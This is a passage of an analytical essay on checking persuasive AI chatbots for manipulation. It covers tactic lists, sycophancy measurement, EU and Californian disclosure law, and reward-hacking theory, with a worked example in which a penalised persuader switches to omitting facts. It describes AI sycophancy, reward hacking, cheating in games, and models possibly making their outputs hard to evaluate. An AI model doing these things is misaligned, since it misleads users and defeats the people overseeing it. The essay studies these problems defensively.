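| Omission | Listed as cherry-picking | No entry | No entry | No entry |

The lists differ partly because they have different purposes. El-Sayed and colleagues wanted to describe how persuasion works, so they include politeness and shared interests. Using their whole list as a filter would be a mistake, because it would block a chatbot for being polite. Wei and colleagues were writing rules for a prosecutor, whom courts expect to argue one side, and their instructions warned the juror that the prosecutor might reveal only part of the evidence. It makes some sense to have no rule against omission in that setting. The bank's customer gets no such warning, and the fee that the savings message leaves out may matter more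 to her than anything in it.

Zeng and colleagues had an entry for exploiting weakness, which they defined as taking advantage of someone's vulnerabilities or insecurities. The courtroom setting also led Wei and colleagues to replace this entry with three narrower ones: belief coercion, impersonating an authority, and misstating the rules of the decision, such as who has the burden of proof. These are easier to recognise in a trial, but none of them covers a chatbot that exploits a customer's anxiety about money. Wei and colleagues do forbid creating dependency, so their list might still cover the reply to the lonely user.

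These differences matter because a tactic that one list allows and another treats as risky may be effective. Wei and colleagues analysed 8,800 transcripts to see which strategies were associated with larger belief shifts, controlling for the strength of each case and for differences between models and prompts. Misrepresentation and false information were near the top, but anchoring, which means getting someone to judge everything against the first figure they hear, was also associated with larger shifts. Wei and colleagues allow anchoring, while El-Sayed and colleagues class it as a cognitive bias that a model can exploit. The analysis shows only a correlation, and the juror whose beliefs shifted was a language model, but it suggests that a developer who adopts a list also accepts someone else's decision about which effective tactics to permit.

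### Measuring flattery

Flattery is a useful test of how much a classifier can learn from the text alone. El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish flattery, which is insincere praise, from sycophancy, in which a language model adjusts its answer to fit the user's view, whatever the correct answer is. Both can win trust. El-Sayed and colleagues cite a 1997 experiment by Fogg and Nass in which, under some conditions, people thought better of their interactions with a computer that praised them.

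Recent tests of manipulation treat flattery and sycophancy unevenly. DarkBench, a 2025 benchmark that Akbulut and colleagues describe, tests models' replies for sycophancy and other manipulative design patterns, such as ways of keeping users engaged. Akbulut and colleagues left flattery and sycophancy out of their own eight cues. The closest item on Liu and colleagues' list is love-bombing (overwhelming someone with affection), which they class as a cult tactic.

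Praise is the easy part to check, because an auditor model can find and count the compliments in a single message. But it can't tell from the message alone whether a compliment is sincere, or at least deserved. The savings chatbot tells the customer that she plans ahead, but it has no grounds for saying so if all it knows is that she keeps £8,000 in a current account. A check with access to the same customer record could detect this. A developer could also ban praise of the reader in sales messages with little loss. The same ban would make a maths tutor less useful, because telling a pupil that she solved a problem well is helpful feedback.

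To measure sycophancy on factual questions, a developer needs to know the right answers. The developer asks the model a set of questions, then asks them again with the user stating a wrong answer:

sycophancy rate = right answers that turn wrong / answers that were right at first

If a model gets 80 out of 100 questions right by itself, and 20 of those 80 turn wrong when the user suggests a wrong answer, the sycophancy rate is 25 per cent. Counting all the wrong answers in the second round would mix sycophancy with ignorance, since the model may not have known the other 20 answers. The user should also state the wrong answer without arguing for it, because a model that changes its mind in response to a good argument isn't being sycophantic.

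Many important questions in persuasion have no agreed answer, so the developer has to compare what the chatbot tells different users. Two simulated customers could have the same income, savings and plans for the money but opposite opinions about savings accounts. If the chatbot tells each of them that she is right, its advice depends on what they want to hear. It can still give them different reasons for the same advice. El-Sayed and colleagues see little harm in tailoring sound arguments to a person's interests, such as telling one traveller that the train is fast and another that it is better for the environment.

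This comparison is harder to make with a persuader, because it argues for the same conclusion with everyone. The savings chatbot will recommend the Harbour Saver to both customers, so it looks consistent on the main question. Sycophancy is more likely to appear in side remarks that win goodwill. For instance, the chatbot might agree with one customer that banks are greedy and with the other that people are too hard on them. A test should therefore compare the chatbot's remarks on topics where it has nothing to sell.

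Software can run all these comparisons, but they take several conversations and give a result for the model as a whole, so they suit training or testing before release. A filter that checks one message at a time can mostly just look for praise. Human ratings aren't a good substitute because, as El-Sayed and colleagues warn, raters may miss sycophancy or even reward it.

### When an emotional appeal is fair

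The main objection to screening for emotion is that honest persuaders appeal to emotion too. A doctor who tells a patient with dangerously high blood pressure that he could have a stroke is right to try to frighten him. A charity that describes a hungry child is trying to make people feel pity and perhaps guilt. A filter that removed every appeal to fear or guilt would make the doctor's warning less clear and the charity's message duller, and might leave the patient worse off. El-Sayed and colleagues accept the general point. They say that a decision can be rational without excluding emotion, and that good reasoning takes relevant emotions into account.

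Defenders of screening can reply that the check can target how persuaders misuse emotion rather than emotion itself, as several of the definitions already do. Liu and colleagues define fear-mongering as exaggerating threats or bad outcomes to scare people into compliance. Their entry on scarcity covers only a false sense of urgency or shortage. The doctor's warning doesn't meet either definition if the risk is real and he describes it accurately.

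This makes the check fairer, but it can no longer work from the wording alone, which was part of the original appeal of tactic classifiers. No one can tell from the words "the offer closes on Friday" whether the urgency is false. Liu and colleagues dealt with this by giving their auditor both the transcript of each conversation and the true situation behind it. The bank's developer could supply a record of past offers, which would show that the Friday deadline creates false urgency even though it passes a fact-check.

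Threats are relatively easy to separate from warnings. El-Sayed and colleagues define a threat as expressing an intention to cause harm or loss, or to withhold a benefit. A doctor who tells a patient that he could have a stroke if he doesn't take his pills is giving a warning, because the doctor has no power to cause the stroke. If the doctor says he will stop treating the patient unless he takes the pills, he is making a threat. Because the difference is in the wording, an auditor model can check whether the speaker says they will cause the harm, without judging how frightening the message is.

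Guilt is harder to screen for. Liu and colleagues define guilt-tripping as making someone feel guilty for refusing a request, even when agreeing would go against their values or interests. Some claims in a charity's appeal can be checked, such as whether £10 really buys a week of meals. But once the facts are right, no further fact determines whether the guilt is excessive, and reasonable people will disagree about how hard a charity may press. A developer could settle for a narrow rule against blaming listeners for harm they didn't cause. Appeals to regret raise the same problem. If the savings offer really were ending for good, the chatbot's remark about missing it would be pushy, but hard to call false urgency.

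The narrow approach also misses the reply to the lonely user, which contains no threat, deadline or exaggerated danger. A developer needs a separate rule against encouraging dependence to catch it. That rule is hard to apply in some cases, because a decent chatbot should also be kind to lonely people. An auditor can check whether the chatbot presents itself as a replacement for other people or encourages the user to contact them.

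## The case for disclosing AI identity and persuasive intent

To screen for guilt or dependence, someone has to decide how hard a charity may press for donations and when kindness to a lonely user goes too far. A disclosure rule avoids those decisions. The bank can keep its message, provided it tells the customer that an AI is trying to sell her a Harbour Saver. She can then decide how much weight to give the rest of the message.

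People who disagree about whether appeals to fear are fair can still agree on a disclosure rule, because it doesn't depend on a theory of manipulation. The rule also applies to tactics that nobody has thought to list. Testing for compliance only requires looking for the notice, and the bank doesn't have to rely on the model to write it. The bank's website can display the notice above the chat window, where the model can't reword it or learn to leave it out.

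There is also a moral argument for disclosure. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) draw on philosophical work to argue that covert influence is objectionable because it conceals its purpose. If they are right, stating the purpose accurately removes part of the wrong, whether or not the listener makes good use of that information.

### How a notice is supposed to help

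The usual explanation comes from consumer psychology. *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) argues that people learn over their lives how others try to persuade them, and use this knowledge to cope with those attempts. A listener draws on what she knows about the topic, the persuader, and persuasion itself. Once she recognises something as a tactic, its meaning changes for her. For example, a customer might enjoy being told "You're clearly someone who plans ahead" until she realises that the remark is part of a sales pitch.

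People can cope with persuasion without resisting it. A customer who wants a savings account may be glad to hear from a salesman, as long as she knows that he is one. She can use what he tells her about the interest rate, ignore his compliments, and ask about the fees he hasn't mentioned.

*A Theory of Psychological Reactance* (Brehm, 1966) describes a less thoughtful response. When people feel that someone is threatening their freedom to choose, they want to restore it, sometimes by doing the opposite of what that person wants. The reaction is stronger when the choice matters more to them. A customer who learns that a machine is trying to steer her savings into a particular account might refuse it out of annoyance, even if it is the best one available.

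Both theories predict that a notice will make a persuader less effective, but only the first gives much reason to welcome this. Suppose an honest message and a misleading one each move customers by 20 points without a notice. If the notice makes customers think harder, the honest message might still move them by 18 points and the misleading one by only 6. If it just annoys them, both might move them by 12. The average effect falls from 20 to 12 in either case, so a fall in the average doesn't show whether customers are defending themselves well.

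### What the two notices convey

Identity disclosure lets the customer know that an AI is writing to her. This may stop her from taking "I'd hate for you to regret missing it" as a sign that somebody at the bank is worried about her. It may also make her less likely to grow attached to the AI. But she still doesn't learn its purpose, since the same notice could appear above messages from an AI maths tutor or political canvasser.

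In an experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, a notice of the chatbot's persuasive intent weakened its influence, but a notice of its AI identity alone did not. The identity notice said that the conversation partner was an AI chatbot, not a person, and that all its messages were AI-generated. The intent notice repeated this and added, "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion." It then stated the position the chatbot would argue for and said it would use facts, evidence and expert opinions. It also disclosed that the chatbot had been instructed not to admit during the conversation that it was trying to persuade anyone, and quoted that part of the instructions word for word.

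In terms of Friestad and Wright's model, the identity notice adds to what people know about the persuader, while the intent notice also prompts them to use what they know about persuasion. Neither notice adds anything if people already know what it says. Someone who opens a chat window on a bank's website and gets five polished paragraphs within a second has probably guessed that no human wrote them, and may also have guessed that the bank wants her business. Intent disclosure should therefore matter most where the purpose is hard to guess, as with a chatbot that offers general financial advice but recommends one bank's accounts over others.

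### What the law requires

European law mostly requires identity disclosure. Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. The current text, as given in the European Commission's *Article 50*, requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people are informed that they are dealing with an AI. The requirement does not apply where this is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect", or to certain systems used in law enforcement. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

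The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret the exception for obvious cases narrowly. A broad reading could have exempted most chatbots, given how many people now use them. According to the guidelines, people's general awareness that chatbots exist doesn't show that they recognise one when they meet it, so the exception should apply only where there is "almost no doubt left". It covers a coding assistant available only to professional developers, but not a chatbot on a public helpdesk. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could read the Act differently.

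The Commission also says that a provider can't comply by relying on a line in the terms and conditions, a vague word such as "assistant", or a general statement that services on a website use AI. One prominent notice before the conversation is usually enough, but the Commission thinks that riskier settings, including financial advice, are likely to need periodic reminders. The chatbot must also disclose that it is an AI when someone asks. Software can test for all of this, but it must do more than search for a phrase. It must check that the notice is visible before the first message and ask the chatbot questions such as "Am I talking to a person?"

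If the bank served customers in the EU, its chatbot would have to identify itself as an AI but wouldn't have to say that it was selling anything. It might not have to identify itself if an employee properly reviewed each message and sent it as the customer's main contact, because the Commission doesn't count that as direct interaction with an AI. The Commission's guidelines come closer to intent disclosure for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks such as negotiating contracts. An agent should disclose that it is artificial and whom it is acting for, which often makes its purpose easy to guess.

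Political advertising has stricter rules under Regulation (EU) 2024/900, which has applied in full since 10 October 2025. The European Commission's *Transparency and targeting of political advertising* explains that political adverts must carry a clear label and indicate, for example, who paid for them and what they cost. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr add that when a sponsor uses personal data to target people, the recipients must also be told the main criteria and the logic behind their selection. They say that the regulation doesn't govern AI chatbots, but they see it as a better model for persuasive chatbots than a bare label. A chatbot label modelled on these rules would name the campaign behind the chatbot and explain why it was contacting that particular voter.

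California's Senate Bill 1001, passed in 2018 and effective from July 2019, was an early US law tying identity disclosure to persuasion. It prohibited misleading people online about a bot's artificial identity in order to deceive them about the content of a message and so sell them something or influence their vote. Disclosing the bot was enough to avoid liability, even without stating its purpose. The state's Senate Bill 243, which took effect in January 2026, covers companion chatbots. Operators must say that the chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person might be misled, and must remind users they know to be minors of this at least every three hours.

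### Banning manipulation instead

The AI Act also bans some manipulation outright, and the ban shows how much harder it is to judge the influence itself. Under Article 5(1)(a), according to the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, a regulator must show that a company sold or used the system and that the system used subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. These must have had the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The distorted behaviour must also have caused significant harm, or be reasonably likely to. *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, stresses that all the conditions must be met together.

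The savings message would probably be allowed under this test, since a withdrawal fee isn't significant harm for most customers. Proving that the message impaired the customer's ability to decide would also take evidence about her, whereas regulators can see directly that a notice is missing. A defender of disclosure can fairly argue that a weak duty that regulators can enforce against thousands of chatbots may protect more people than a strong ban that they can rarely apply.

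The two rules can also work together. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) reports that the Commission contrasts manipulation with "lawful persuasion", which is transparent and respects individual autonomy. The Commission says that deceptive techniques may fall under the ban even with a notice, if they distort people's behaviour enough and meet the other conditions.

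### Checking whether the stated intent is true

Software can confirm that a notice of intent appeared, but not that it was accurate. The bank could write "This assistant will help you compare savings accounts" above a chatbot instructed to recommend only the Harbour Saver, and a program that looked for a statement of purpose would pass it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that a disclosure of purpose depends on what the deployer (the organisation using the AI) reports, so they argue that such disclosures should be binding and auditable.

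How much work the audit takes depends on what the notice claims:

| Statement in the notice | Evidence an auditor would need |
|---|---|
| "You are chatting with an AI" | How the service works |
| "It works for the bank" | The bank's contracts and payments |
| "Its instructions are to persuade you to open a Harbour Saver" | The instructions the model received for this conversation |
| "We trained it to increase account openings" | The training reward and training data |
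| "It will persuade you with facts about rates and fees" | A sample of its conversations |

Checking instructions could become fairly easy. The bank could store the exact instructions the model received for each conversation, and software could compare them with the passage quoted in the notice. An auditor would still have to make sure that the stored copy was genuine and that the bank hadn't quoted only the harmless parts. Companies may also object to publishing instructions that competitors could copy. An independent auditor could read them in confidence and confirm that a shorter notice was fair, but the public would then have to trust the auditor.

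Responsibility is harder to assign for intent than for identity. Article 50(1) puts the duty to disclose identity on the provider, usually the company that developed the system and sells it under its own name. That makes sense for identity, because every copy of the system is an AI. But a provider with a thousand business customers may not know what each one has told the system to sell, and the customers may know little about how the provider trained it. An accurate notice of intent could need information from both.

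### When nobody wrote the aim down

Suppose the bank instructed the chatbot only to answer customers' questions about their accounts, but during training rewarded it whenever a customer opened a Harbour Saver. An audit of the instructions would find nothing wrong. An honest notice would have to describe the reward instead: "We trained this assistant by rewarding conversations that ended with a customer opening an account." For Wei and colleagues' Old Bailey experiments, the notice could state that the prosecutor was rewarded during training for making jurors more confident of guilt. An auditor could check either statement against the training code.

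The case would be harder if the bank had rewarded only high satisfaction ratings. Customers who have just opened an account may feel pleased with themselves and give better ratings, so the model could learn to sell accounts although nobody at the bank asked it to. The Commission says in its guidelines on prohibited practices that a system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or because such techniques can game human feedback, even if the provider never intended it. The ban can still cover such a system. A rule that made the bank disclose its own intentions would miss this case, because the bank could truthfully report that it had no intent to persuade.

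Asking the model about its aims wouldn't settle the matter, since its answer comes from the same training and may not match what it does. A better notice would report measured effects: "In our tests, customers who used this assistant were more likely to open a Harbour Saver than customers who read the same facts on our website." This also avoids the question of whether a language model can intend anything. But to write it, the bank would have to run a trial with real customers and repeat it when the model changed, so disclosure would no longer be an easy check.

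A company could avoid the expense by warning everyone that "this assistant may influence your decisions". Customers would learn nothing about that particular assistant, because the same is true of almost any chatbot. If every service carried the warning, people would soon stop reading it. The Commission already warns of "banner blindness" with ordinary AI labels.

### Leaving the work to the listener

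Critics can object that disclosure makes the victim responsible for the defence. The bank writes one sentence, and every customer has to notice it, remember it and work out how far to discount what follows. A customer can't learn from the notice that the three-year average hides a falling rate, and if she loses money, the bank can reply that it warned her. People who are lonely, frightened or very young are the least able to do this, and knowing about an attempt to influence them may not protect them. The AI Act's ban on manipulation accordingly extends to techniques that people may be unable to resist even when they are aware of them.

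Defenders can reply that disclosure needn't excuse anything else. The European Commission explains that complying with the AI Act's transparency rules doesn't make a system lawful, and consumer law still prohibits misleading omissions. A bank that discloses its aim but hides a fee could still be breaking the law. Disclosure can also help people other than the listener. Journalists can compare what a campaign's chatbot is told to argue in different towns, and a regulator can see which companies train their chatbots to sell. A company that has to publish its chatbot's instructions may also be less likely to include "exploit the customer's fear of missing out".

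There is a good case for disclosure by political campaigns and large companies, which have reputations to lose and critics who will read the notices. The case is much weaker for private conversations with companion chatbots. Few outsiders see those conversations, and a user who has no one else to talk to may continue regardless of the notice.

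## The case that a persuader will work around any fixed list

Even if the bank verified every claim in its messages, screened them for pressure and displayed a notice, it would still be relying on a fixed list of checks. There are two independent reasons to doubt that such a list can be enough. Economists and machine learning researchers have found that rewarding what an evaluation covers draws effort away from what it leaves out, so training may push a persuader towards whatever works and isn't on the list. Some philosophers argue that a message can be manipulative because of how the speaker chose it. If they are right, no test of the words will find that kind of manipulation.

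### Rewarding only what is measured

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to become a worse guide once people try to score well on it. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of universities that rejected their best-qualified applicants to look more selective and improve their ratings.

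In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom worked out a version of this problem for jobs with several parts. If an employer pays only for the parts it can measure easily, workers shift effort to those parts and neglect the rest. For instance, a teacher whose pay depends on test results will probably spend less time on anything that isn't on the test.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this result to AI. They assume that a good output has several qualities, that the evaluation covers only some of them, and that the model has limited effort to divide among them. The effort that goes into each quality depends on its weight:

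weight of a quality the evaluation covers = λr + (1 − λ)w

weight of a quality it doesn't cover = (1 − λ)w

Here w is how much the developer cares about the quality, and r is how much the evaluation rewards it. The term λ, between 0 and 1, is high if the model's behaviour follows the evaluation closely and low if the model has mostly absorbed the developer's real aims.

In an example with made-up numbers, a developer cares equally about a chatbot's accuracy and completeness (w = 1 for both) but checks only accuracy (r = 1). If λ is 0.5, accuracy has a weight of 1 and completeness a weight of 0.5. If quality also grows with the square root of effort, the chatbot will put 80 per cent of its effort into accuracy and 20 per cent into completeness, although the developer would prefer an even split.

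Wang and Huang prove that, under their assumptions, a model never puts more effort into a quality the evaluation doesn't cover than the developer would want, and usually puts in less. They conclude that reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing what the developer wanted, is built into any limited evaluation. But the proof doesn't establish that the loss is large. In the example, overall quality is only about 5 per cent below its best possible level. If λ is 0.9, effort splits 99 to 1 and the loss is 23 per cent. The size of the loss therefore depends heavily on how far the model has absorbed the developer's aims, which the theorem doesn't specify.

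Persuasion is a harder case than this model suggests. In the example, completeness declines only because it is neglected. But leaving things out can help the bank's chatbot persuade, because a customer who hears about the withdrawal fee is less likely to open the account.

### When a high score can go with a bad result

A reward that software can compute is usually a proxy for what the developer really wants. The bank's proxy might be how far the customer's beliefs shift, minus a penalty for each flagged tactic, while a decent bank really wants customers to choose accounts that suit them. Skalse and colleagues call a proxy hackable if one way of behaving can score higher on it than another that is actually better.

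They illustrate this with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen that matter equally to its owner. If the owner rewards the robot for the attic and the bedroom but forgets the kitchen, the robot can't raise its score by doing a worse job overall. If the owner rewards it only for the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the two clean rooms. Roughly, an incomplete reward is safe in this setting if everything it leaves out matters no more, in total, than any one thing it includes.

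Most lists of manipulative tactics would fail that test. Suppose a developer penalises compliments but has no rule about omission. A savings message that drops the compliment and hides the fee will then score higher than one that keeps the compliment and states the fee, even though the customer would be better off with the second message.

Skalse and colleagues also prove, much more generally, that if a system can mix its behaviours in any proportion, a proxy is completely safe only if it ranks every possible policy (way of behaving) exactly as the developer would, or gives them all the same score. This is because each reward is like a compass direction, and unless two directions are identical, some step will take you forward along one and backward along the other.

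This theorem establishes that training could raise the score while making the result worse, but not that it will. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) describes the standard as "clearly too restrictive", and Skalse and colleagues call their own definition conservative. They also cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which training on a flawed proxy led to reward hacking in only five of nine settings.

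When hacking occurs, it can start suddenly. In some experiments that Skalse and colleagues describe, the proxy and the true result improved together at first, then the true result collapsed while the proxy kept rising. A bank that reviewed its chatbot carefully early in training and then relied on the automatic score could miss the change.

Recent models still hack their rewards. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports tests of five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in text-based games. Instructions to obey the rules reduced cheating but didn't eliminate it, and most models cheated more as the games became harder. Games differ greatly from sales conversations, but if persuasion works similarly, cheating will be most common where the honest case is weakest.

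### A worked example

The argument about optimisation is easier to assess with numbers, so here is an invented example. A prosecutor like the one in the Old Bailey experiments can use several tactics. Each raises the juror's belief in the defendant's guilt by g, the check flags it with probability p, and each flag costs a penalty L. Averaged over many attempts in training, a tactic is worth

value = g − Lp

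The table gives the value of three tactics at L = 0.3, the penalty that Wei and colleagues used, and at a much larger penalty. All the gains and probabilities are made up.

| Tactic | Gain (g) | Chance of a flag (p) | Value at L = 0.3 | Value at L = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated witness | 0.25 | 0.9 | −0.02 | −1.55 |
| Overstated evidence | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.05 | −0.80 |
| Omission | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

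Without a penalty, the fabricated witness is the most valuable tactic and omission is the least. At L = 0.3, the penalty for the fabricated witness exceeds its gain, and omission becomes the most valuable. A larger penalty makes the other two tactics even less valuable but doesn't affect omission, because omission's penalty is multiplied by zero.

Whether this counts as leftover manipulation or displacement depends on how the tactics compete. If the prosecutor can use as many as it likes and their gains add up, it will use fabrication, overstated evidence and omission without the check, and only the last two with it. The omission is then left over, because the prosecutor would have used it anyway. If the argument has room for only one tactic, the check moves the prosecutor from fabrication to omission. This is displacement, because the juror now hears an argument with a misleading omission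 that the prosecutor would not otherwise have used.

Omission can compete with other tactics even though leaving out a fact takes no words. Once an invented witness has made a juror 95 per cent sure of the defendant's guilt, hiding the defendant's alibi gains very little, because the juror can't become much surer. Without the witness, hiding the alibi may gain a lot.

So far the prosecutor has had no honest option. If we add an honest argument with a gain of 0.18 and a 2 per cent chance of a false alarm, it is worth 0.174 at L = 0.3, which is more than omission is worth. A prosecutor who can use only one tactic now responds to the same check by switching from fabrication to the honest argument, as the check's designers wanted.

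Much of the dispute about displacement is therefore about whether the best option that escapes the check is an honest one. It may well be when the case is strong. But if the evidence against the defendant is thin and the honest argument gains only 0.10, omission again gains more. Similarly, if the Harbour Saver is the best account for most customers, the bank may sell it as well with an honest comparison of rates and fees as with anything else. But if a rival offers a better rate and no fee, an honest comparison won't sell many accounts.

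The example also gives a reason not to make penalties too large. At L = 2, the 2 per cent false-alarm rate reduces the value of the honest argument to 0.14, less than the 0.15 for omission. The two are equal at L = 1.5, and any larger penalty makes omission the better choice for the prosecutor. A developer who responds to manipulation by raising the penalty needs a check that very rarely flags honest messages.

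The prosecutor can also combine an honest argument with an omission. If there is room for two tactics, the unchecked prosecutor will fabricate a witness and overstate the evidence. At L = 0.3, it will make the honest argument and leave out whatever weakens it. The check makes the prosecutor's claims more truthful but also leads it to omit more. Training experiments are needed to find out whether real models respond this way, because the example assumes that training finds the best option and that the gain from each tactic doesn't depend on what else the message contains.

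### Manipulation that isn't in the words

All of this assumes that manipulation consists of tactics, and that people can add each tactic to the list once they notice it. Some philosophers doubt that. Robert Noggle surveys their theories in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026). Most hold that manipulation bypasses the target's reason, tricks them, or pressures them.

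The three automatic checks fit these theories fairly well. Claim verification guards against one kind of trickery, tactic classifiers look for pressure, and a notice helps with influence that works by being hidden. But Noggle finds counterexamples to each theory taken alone. Nagging and guilt trips are rarely hidden, for example, and peer pressure needn't involve trickery. Some philosophers respond that manipulation is either trickery or pressure, which is much like running two checks side by side. Noggle objects that this doesn't explain what the two have in common.

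One possible answer is the speaker's attitude. Noggle quotes the philosopher Claudia Mills, who says that a manipulator treats reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers". Mills thinks manipulators pass off bad reasons as good ones. But Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, points out that if a manipulator treats reasons as levers and cares only about what works, she will use good reasons whenever they work best. Gorin concludes that a person can manipulate someone using only good reasons and sound arguments.

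In one of Gorin's examples, a man plans to tell you an outrageous lie in two months. To win your trust, he spends those months giving you sensible advice, making true claims you can easily verify, and criticising other people when they lie. He then has to leave the country and never tells the lie. Gorin thinks the man was manipulating you all along, although everything he told you was sound.

In another example, a presidential candidate cares only about global warming but knows she would lose if she campaigned on it. She finds out which other policies are popular, argues for them persuasively and wins. Gorin adds that these policies may also be the right ones, which would give her voters good reasons to support her. He still considers her manipulative, because she chose them only to get into office and pursue environmental policies that most of her voters oppose.

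A critic could say that the candidate misled voters by hiding her real priorities, and that her good arguments played no part in misleading them. The planned lie is a better example for Gorin but a smaller problem for automatic checks. If a chatbot spent months building trust so that customers would believe a lie, a fact-checker might still catch the lie when it came. A chatbot would be harder to catch if it built trust with good budgeting advice and then used that trust to sell an unsuitable account, making only true claims.

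A human adviser might study the customer's finances, believe that the Harbour Saver suits her, and write a short message explaining why. A chatbot trained only to open accounts might produce the same message word for word, because that wording sold best in tests. If Gorin is right, the chatbot's message could be manipulative while the adviser's is not. But any check based only on the message's text must classify both the same way, however long its list of tactics.

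### Indifference to the listener's reasons

Gorin's examples involve people with secret plans, and it is unclear whether a language model can have one. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, offers a theory that doesn't need a secret plan. He defines manipulation as careless influence. Someone acts manipulatively if they

- aim to get another person to do, think or feel something by some method, and
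- disregard whether that method reveals to the person any reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it.

Klenk also describes the attitude as a thought the manipulator might have, perhaps unconsciously. The manipulator would have chosen the same method even if it hadn't revealed any of the other person's reasons.

In *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024), Klenk renames this attitude "indifference", because "careless" wrongly suggested that manipulators are lazy. He applies the theory to machines by looking at the function that explains why a system produces a particular output, whatever its designers intended. His example is YouTube's recommendations, which he says optimise for a goal without regard to whether a video gives the user any reason to watch it.

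An outcome-only reward fits this description closely. The Old Bailey prosecutor got no reward for giving the juror good reasons, so it learned to write as it did because that moved the juror. On Klenk's theory, a persuader trained this way is manipulative even when everything it writes is true, polite and relevant.

It is less clear what the theory implies once a developer adds checks. One could argue that a penalty for false claims changes nothing, since the persuader still picks whatever works best from the remaining options. But the penalty also helps explain why the persuader uses true claims, and the developer added it to protect the listener's reasoning. Noggle mentions a related proposal, that an algorithm manipulates people if its designer took too little care to prevent manipulative influence. On that view, running good checks might be part of taking enough care, so adding them could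 make the same persuader no longer manipulative.

The main objection to Klenk's theory is that it makes manipulation too common. A shopkeeper who puts cakes by the till isn't trying to reveal anyone's reasons for eating cake, so the theory would count the display as manipulative. Klenk accepts that many economic transactions will count as manipulative, and replies that manipulation in his sense isn't always wrong. His position is consistent, but it weakens the case against automatic checks. If a chatbot subject to these checks is manipulative only in the way a cake display is, regulators may reasonably give other problems priority.

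El-Sayed and colleagues' definition would also exclude many of these cases, because it requires likely damage to a person's ability to decide well. If the bank's chatbot gave the customer true, relevant and complete information, it seems unlikely to have damaged her ability to decide well, even if it had learned to give such information only because doing so sold accounts.

Indifference still matters, because a persuader that uses good reasons only for their effect will drop them when something else works better. This connects the philosophical argument to the one about optimisation. The checks may remove the methods that currently work better than honesty, but they don't make the persuader prefer honesty for its own sake.

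A test of indifference is possible if it uses more than one message. Klenk suggests comparing the method someone chose with the one they would have chosen if they had been trying to reveal reasons, though he admits that his theory is difficult to turn into a practical test. A developer could at least try to build one for software. The bank could double the withdrawal fee in a simulation, or invent a customer who needs her money in spring, and see whether the chatbot still recommends the Harbour Saver in the same words. If the recommendation stays the same when facts that should matter change, that is good evidence of indifference. The test takes several conversations, and someone has to decide which facts should matter, but it could be largely automatic.

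### Does a check need a definition?

*An Elusive Concept* (2025) raises the suspicion that no definition can capture manipulation. According to Noggle, the philosopher Felicia Ackerman argues that manipulation is linked to features such as deceptiveness, pressure and shrewdness, but that no single feature is necessary or sufficient. If she is right, there will always be unclear cases, and nobody could prove that a list of manipulative tactics was complete.

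But a rule can reduce harm without defining the thing it is meant to reduce. Speed limits save lives even though a driver can keep to the limit and still drive dangerously. Noggle cites several authors who take a similar view of manipulation. Anne Barnhill, for instance, suggests identifying the specific feature of an influence that makes people complain, and asking whether that feature is a problem. Fabricating an award or threatening to freeze a customer's account is wrong whether or not it counts as manipulation. Automatic checks therefore don't seem to have to wait for philosophers to agree on what manipulation is.

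It is a weaker answer to the argument about optimisation, because a rule that stops one harmful act may encourage another. The result can still be an improvement. In the example with three tactics, the check reduces the shift in the juror's belief from 0.25 to 0.15, and in a real trial the defence could point out what the prosecutor had omitted. The bank's customer has no defence lawyer. She might also lose more money from a hidden fee than from an imaginary award, even if the award would have influenced her more. A developer should therefore compare how much harm each tactic does as well as how far it moves people.

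### Adding to the list

Another reply is that the list needn't stay fixed. A developer who finds that a chatbot has started to hide fees can add hidden fees to the next version of the check. Wang and Huang are pessimistic about this, comparing the history of reward hacking to a game of whack-a-mole in which each correction tends to lead to gaming somewhere else.

The worked example gives more reason for hope, because an incomplete list can work. If there is room for only one tactic, the developer only has to add to the list until every unlisted dishonest tactic is worth less than the honest argument. If the honest argument is worth 0.174, the developer can ignore any tactic worth less than that. If it is worth only 0.05, the developer will have many more tactics to find. Updating the list is therefore most likely to succeed for products and causes with a good honest case.

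Somebody also has to notice the new tactics. An automatic check won't flag tactics it doesn't cover, so people need to read transcripts or measure what happens to customers. Automatic checks were supposed to avoid this labor. A developer could do it for a sample of conversations before each update, which is still far less work than reading them all.

The list may also have to grow faster than the system it covers. Wang and Huang consider AI agents with tools, such as software for searching or sending messages. They argue that the number of things to evaluate grows roughly with the square of the number of tools, because each new tool can combine with every existing one. For example, a chatbot that could see customers' balances and choose when to write might learn to send the savings message late on payday. A check of the text alone would find nothing new. However, Wang and Huang's estimate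 assumes that a steady share of these combinations matters, which may not hold for persuasion.

Wang and Huang conjecture that, past some level of ability, a model will gain more by making its outputs hard to evaluate than by improving them, though they say they haven't proved this. If that happened, adding checks to the list might not help, because the persuader could also learn to avoid the existing ones.

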